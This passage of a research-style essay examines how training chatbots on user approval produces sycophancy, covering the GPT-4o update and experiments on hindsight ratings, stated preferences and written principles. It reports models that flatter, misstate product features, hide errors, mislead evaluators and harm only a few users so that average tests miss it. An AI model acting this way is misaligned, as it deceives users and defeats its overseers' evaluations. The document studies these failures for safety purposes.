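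The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users had rewarded harm, the scores did not differ. Such tests measure typical behaviour, and this model behaved badly only with particular people.

The researchers simulated all of the users and decided what those users would reward. They admit that the setting in which users enjoy a harmful choice is unrealistic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find a harmful strategy when users reward one, but it does not show how many real people would reward it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small and old by current standards. Harmful behaviour increased in the same way in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those also date from 2024.

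A 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues gives some reason to think that the basic problem remains. They tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with a greater risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The test used artificial prompts and measured only the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained with that model would learn to target anyone.

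### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

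OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates a model's answers with several reward signals during training. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

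A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply to the person who has quarrelled with a friend one point above the flattering reply, while user ratings put the flattering reply two points ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the chatbot goes from being frank 98% of the time to flattering 88% of the time. (OpenAI's account doesn't give its actual weights.)

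OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company could hardly have detected the flattery from its trial with users, which measured thumbs-ups, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will score higher on a test that measures approval.

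OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

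The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is the clearest case of approval misleading a developer in practice, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't report results for the same update without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

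### What approval still contributes

Training on approval has also made models more useful. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on general human preferences made a chatbot's answers more accurate, even though nobody had rewarded accuracy directly. OpenAI calls user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who ignored these ratings would miss many broken or irrelevant answers.

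A thumbs-down isn't always evidence of a bad answer, though. In the booking experiment, simulated users tended to give one when the chatbot honestly reported an error, so even training on negative ratings alone could have taught the model to hide its mistakes.

Developers now combine approval with other signals. In 2025, OpenAI listed its signals as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, its published principles for how its models should behave. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants, alongside examples that models generate from written principles like these. They warn that most of the human feedback captures people's short-term preferences.

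After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when users in a trial liked the model. These changes directly address the mistake it made in April. But if OpenAI looks only at the average test result, it could miss a chatbot that flatters 2% of its users. A better test would give the model the same request from a confident user and a dependent one, and compare the replies.

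Training needs to rely less on approval when a task's answers can be checked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual rather than apparent correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. But the check has to be thorough. The programming model that misled evaluators had also trained on a check that covered only the two simplest tests for each problem.

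No such check exists for a reply to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. A developer can write a principle that the chatbot should be frank and kind, but a person or another model still has to judge whether a particular reply follows it. If the judge has only the asker's account of the quarrel, a flattering reply may seem to follow it.

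## Whether better signals than immediate approval can be collected

A developer who wants a better signal than a thumbs-up on advice about, say, a quarrel has to ask people different questions, ask them later, or write down what a good reply should do.

### Ratings given after the outcome

A rating at the end of a chat is partly a forecast, because people who like a piece of advice usually expect it to turn out well. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or just by making people more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to stop false optimism from raising ratings by having evaluators rate the advice only after they have seen what followed.

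Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and people who acted on bad advice could come to harm. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation therefore uses a language model to predict what happens after the user acts, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. Developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by describing it attractively.

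The main test was an online shop where customers had to ask a chatbot about the products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0 for benefit, and one who bought a television without the resolution they needed scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable television scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable set was $400 scored 0.8.

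When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings given before the outcome, the ratings rose steadily while the benefit to customers fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When the ratings were given after a simulated outcome instead, ratings and benefit rose together. A language model played both the customers and the judges during training, but 200 people then tried chatbots trained each way.

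| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so a company that collected ratings only at the end of the chat could not have told them apart. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, hindsight training slightly improved the model's score from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings worsened it to 0.700.

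A shop suits this method unusually well because the researchers told participants what to look for and knew which products had it. To simulate the end of a quarrel, a language model would have to predict from one side of the story whether a particular friend will forgive. If the model were trained on stories in which apologies usually work, its predictions would favour advice to apologise even when this friend would only be annoyed.

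Developers could instead wait a month and ask the user what happened. A good apology can fail because the friend was having a bad week, so luck would affect the answers. Luck averages out over thousands of users, but only if people whose apologies failed are as likely to answer as those whose apologies worked.

### Asking people what they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. Twitter's main feed favoured tweets that a user was likely to share, reply to or linger over. In February 2023, each of 806 users judged about twenty tweets: the top ten from that feed and the ten latest from accounts they followed.

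Users wanted the tweets in Twitter's main feed only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the main feed's political tweets less than the latest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had still found that the main feed kept people on the site for longer.

The researchers then ranked each user's tweets by the user's answers, counting "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. Compared with the main feed, these tweets expressed less anger and made users happier. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but mostly because the ranking had removed tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in the main feed.

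People may sincerely want to read insults about their opponents, and asking them what they want won't change that. But the side effect may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues mention research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion.

Nobody used the new feed. Users also said how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted it in the same survey, so some of the extra happiness follows from how the researchers chose the tweets. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome. But it would have to predict most of the users' answers, and optimising those predictions could go wrong in the same ways as optimising a reward model.

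### Letting users steer

People can also train a system by refusing things they would enjoy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses a mathematical model to work out how much this burdens them. As in Kleinberg's model of scrolling, the user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self can refuse what the system offers, and the system is optimised for long visits.

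Suppose a user gets a benefit of 8 from a flattering conversation and 10 from a frank one, but the flattering one lasts twenty minutes and the frank one ten. If enough other users like flattery, the system will offer it by default. This user can refuse it, which reveals what they want, and the system will then offer frank conversations. Refusing costs 8 once, and each later conversation brings 2 more than it would have done, so the user breaks even after five conversations. In general, refusing is worthwhile only if

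Horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(a) is the benefit of the tempting option, r(b) is the benefit of the better one, and the horizon is how many interactions ahead the user effectively looks. If the flattering conversation were worth 9, the user would have to look ten conversations ahead to turn it down. The system will keep flattering a user who looks less far ahead, because that user will keep accepting it.

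A button for showing disinterest can help, even if using it takes some effort. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 1. The user can press it and still accept flattering conversations just under half the time, because the system then gets slightly less time than it would from always having frank conversations. The user's initial loss falls from 8 to about 5, and the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

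Shirali did not test the model on people, and assumed that users know how much each option benefits them. That assumption is doubtful for advice, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering chatbot was as objective as the critical one. Users also have to do the steering themselves, and those who would gain most from frank advice may be the least likely to ask for it.

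### Surveys over several weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions of the chatbot warm and sociable and others formal and distant by directly altering the activity inside a language model. The warm versions' replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experience.

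After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Participants also answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough to make an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. The first day's ratings therefore overstated people's later preference for the warm versions and did not show that warmth would have no detectable effect on well-being.

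Asking people about helpfulness worked as well as waiting. They did not find the warm versions more helpful than the distant ones, and this changed little over the month. But helpfulness ratings aren't always this robust. Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues rated a flattering chatbot as more helpful.

Well-being surveys are hard to use for training because a single survey after twenty conversations of ten replies each would have to serve as the score for all 200 replies. They are better suited to comparing two finished versions of a chatbot, with users randomly assigned to each. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of this kind, testing whether the well-being app Flourish makes students happier or stops them from becoming less happy. Only a comparison group would reveal the benefit if, during a stressful term, the app kept its users' scores steady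 while other students' scores fell.

A system that maximised survey scores could persuade people to think better of their lives, as Plant feared, without improving anything else. It could also raise the average score by driving unhappy users away.

### When the later self has changed too

Asking people later doesn't help if the system has changed what they want. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, participants who had talked to the warm versions of the chatbot rated their desire for future AI companionship about 6 points higher out of 100 than those who had talked to the distant versions. A single conversation had no clear effect a month later. Among all participants, 23% grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less.

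Ordinary use can affect ratings as well. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How useful they found it and how close it seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

Simulated hindsight corrects people's false forecasts but not changes in what they want. If a chatbot convinces a customer that high resolution doesn't matter, the customer can learn exactly what they bought and still give the highest rating.

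Developers could ask people how they would like a chatbot to treat them before they start using it, and compare their answers with what they say later. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show which answer to follow, because people also change their minds when they learn something.

### Judging replies against written principles

A principle written in advance does not change with a user's mood or habits. Laukkonen and colleagues describe constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using explicit principles and developers use the results as training data. A principle against telling people they were right merely to please them would count against a flattering reply even if every judge liked it.

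The evidence that such principles reduce sycophancy is indirect and mixed. In 2025, OpenAI listed agreement with its published principles among its training signals, and GPT-4o began to flatter people the same year. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that had been trained to favour honesty, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Neither case shows that the principles were useless, since the models might have been worse without them.

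*Tailored to you* reports a more encouraging observation. During a pilot, the researchers noticed their chatbot making conversations more emotional. They added an instruction not to do this, and after further pilots they judged that it worked well enough. This was an informal check of instructions rather than training, and it didn't concern flattery. A direct test would train the same model with and without a principle against flattery, then compare how often each version sided with people whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

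*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when researchers rather than users decide what counts as good content on social media. The researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which favoured content such as compassionate posts, posts likely to interest supporters of both parties, or reliable news.

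Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. This included a drop of about 1.5 degrees, on a 100-degree scale, in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Well-being did not detectably change, and people reported more bad experiences on the platforms. Use of Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while use of X rose by about 20 seconds a day. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed.

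A weakness of principles is that someone other than the user chooses them. A company that writes "encourage reconciliation" takes a view of friendship that some users reject. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that an assistant's principles should come from fair deliberation across society and include laws and norms as well as ethical standards. Laukkonen and colleagues would have users authorise such guidance themselves, but a user who agrees to frank advice in general has not agreed to a company's opinion about which friendships are worth saving.

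### Using approval without maximising it

Developers could train a model on other signals and check approval only afterwards, investigating any kind of reply that many people dislike. Training would then not reward flattery. But if the developers made twenty versions and released the one people liked most, they would still be optimising for approval. In the earlier example where benefit and error vary equally, half of that version's lead in approval would, on average, come from error.

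Approval can also be one signal among several, but in a weighted total, enough approval can make up for any amount of dishonesty. Developers can avoid this by setting minimum standards for the other signals or by using approval only to break ties. Milli and colleagues did something similar when they ranked tweets by stated preference and broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the user's own side. Minimum standards still depend on whoever checks them, and a model can find a way round a check, as the booking chatbot did when it learned to discourage bookings.

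Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, by stopping training early or by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the earlier calculation, the chatbot flattered 73% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, was 1. Doubling β would lower this only to 62%, and no value of β would bring it below its starting rate of 50%, because flattery still scores higher. Such limits reduce the damage from a bad signal, but also the gains from a good one.

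Whether a limit helps therefore depends on how the signal goes wrong. In the experiments that used a large reward model in place of people, the model's scores rose at first and later fell, so stopping in time would have kept most of the gain. In the simulated shop, customers' benefit declined steadily while the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Stopping sooner would have reduced the harm, but not training on those ratings at all would have been better.

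### The signals compared

| Signal | What it measures | When developers collect it | How a system could game it | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Liking for the reply, and a forecast of how it will turn out | At the end of the chat | Flattery and false optimism | Those who follow choices, if the user can judge the reply; those who follow feelings, as evidence about that moment |
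| Rating after the outcome | Satisfaction with what happened | Weeks later, or after a simulation | Changing what the user wants | Those who correct preferences, and many who follow choices |
| Stated preference | What the user says they want more of | At any time, ideally when calm | Shaping the user's tastes | Those who follow choices; those who correct preferences, if the user is informed |
| Deliberate steering | What the user will give something up to get | During use | Making refusal tiresome | Those who follow choices, and those who correct preferences |
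| Well-being survey | Feelings, or satisfaction with life | Before and after several weeks | Talking users into contentment, or losing the unhappy ones | Those who follow feelings; others as partial evidence |
| Written principles | Whether a reply meets a standard | As soon as the reply exists | Following the wording but not the purpose | Those who look beyond preferences, if the standard names real goods; others if users endorse it |

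### The quarrel, with better signals

Suppose the person who quarrelled with a friend had told the chatbot weeks earlier, while calm, that they wanted frank advice even when upset. That would be a good reason to give them the frank reply now, and better evidence of what they want than a thumbs-up late at night. The chatbot could also offer a button for requesting franker replies, but someone who is angry and enjoying the sympathy probably won't press it.

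A rating given a month later would reveal a mistake if the asker missed the friend and regretted not writing. But if the chatbot had spent that month persuading them that real friends never criticise, they might be content with the loss. The rating would then not show the mistake, and a survey of their well-being might not either.

A written principle could require the chatbot to ask why the friend had cancelled before it takes sides. A judge can check whether a reply does this without knowing who was in the wrong. A developer could then use approval to choose among the replies that pass. People would probably approve more of kinder wording, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues a warm tone made no clear difference to how people judged a dispute.
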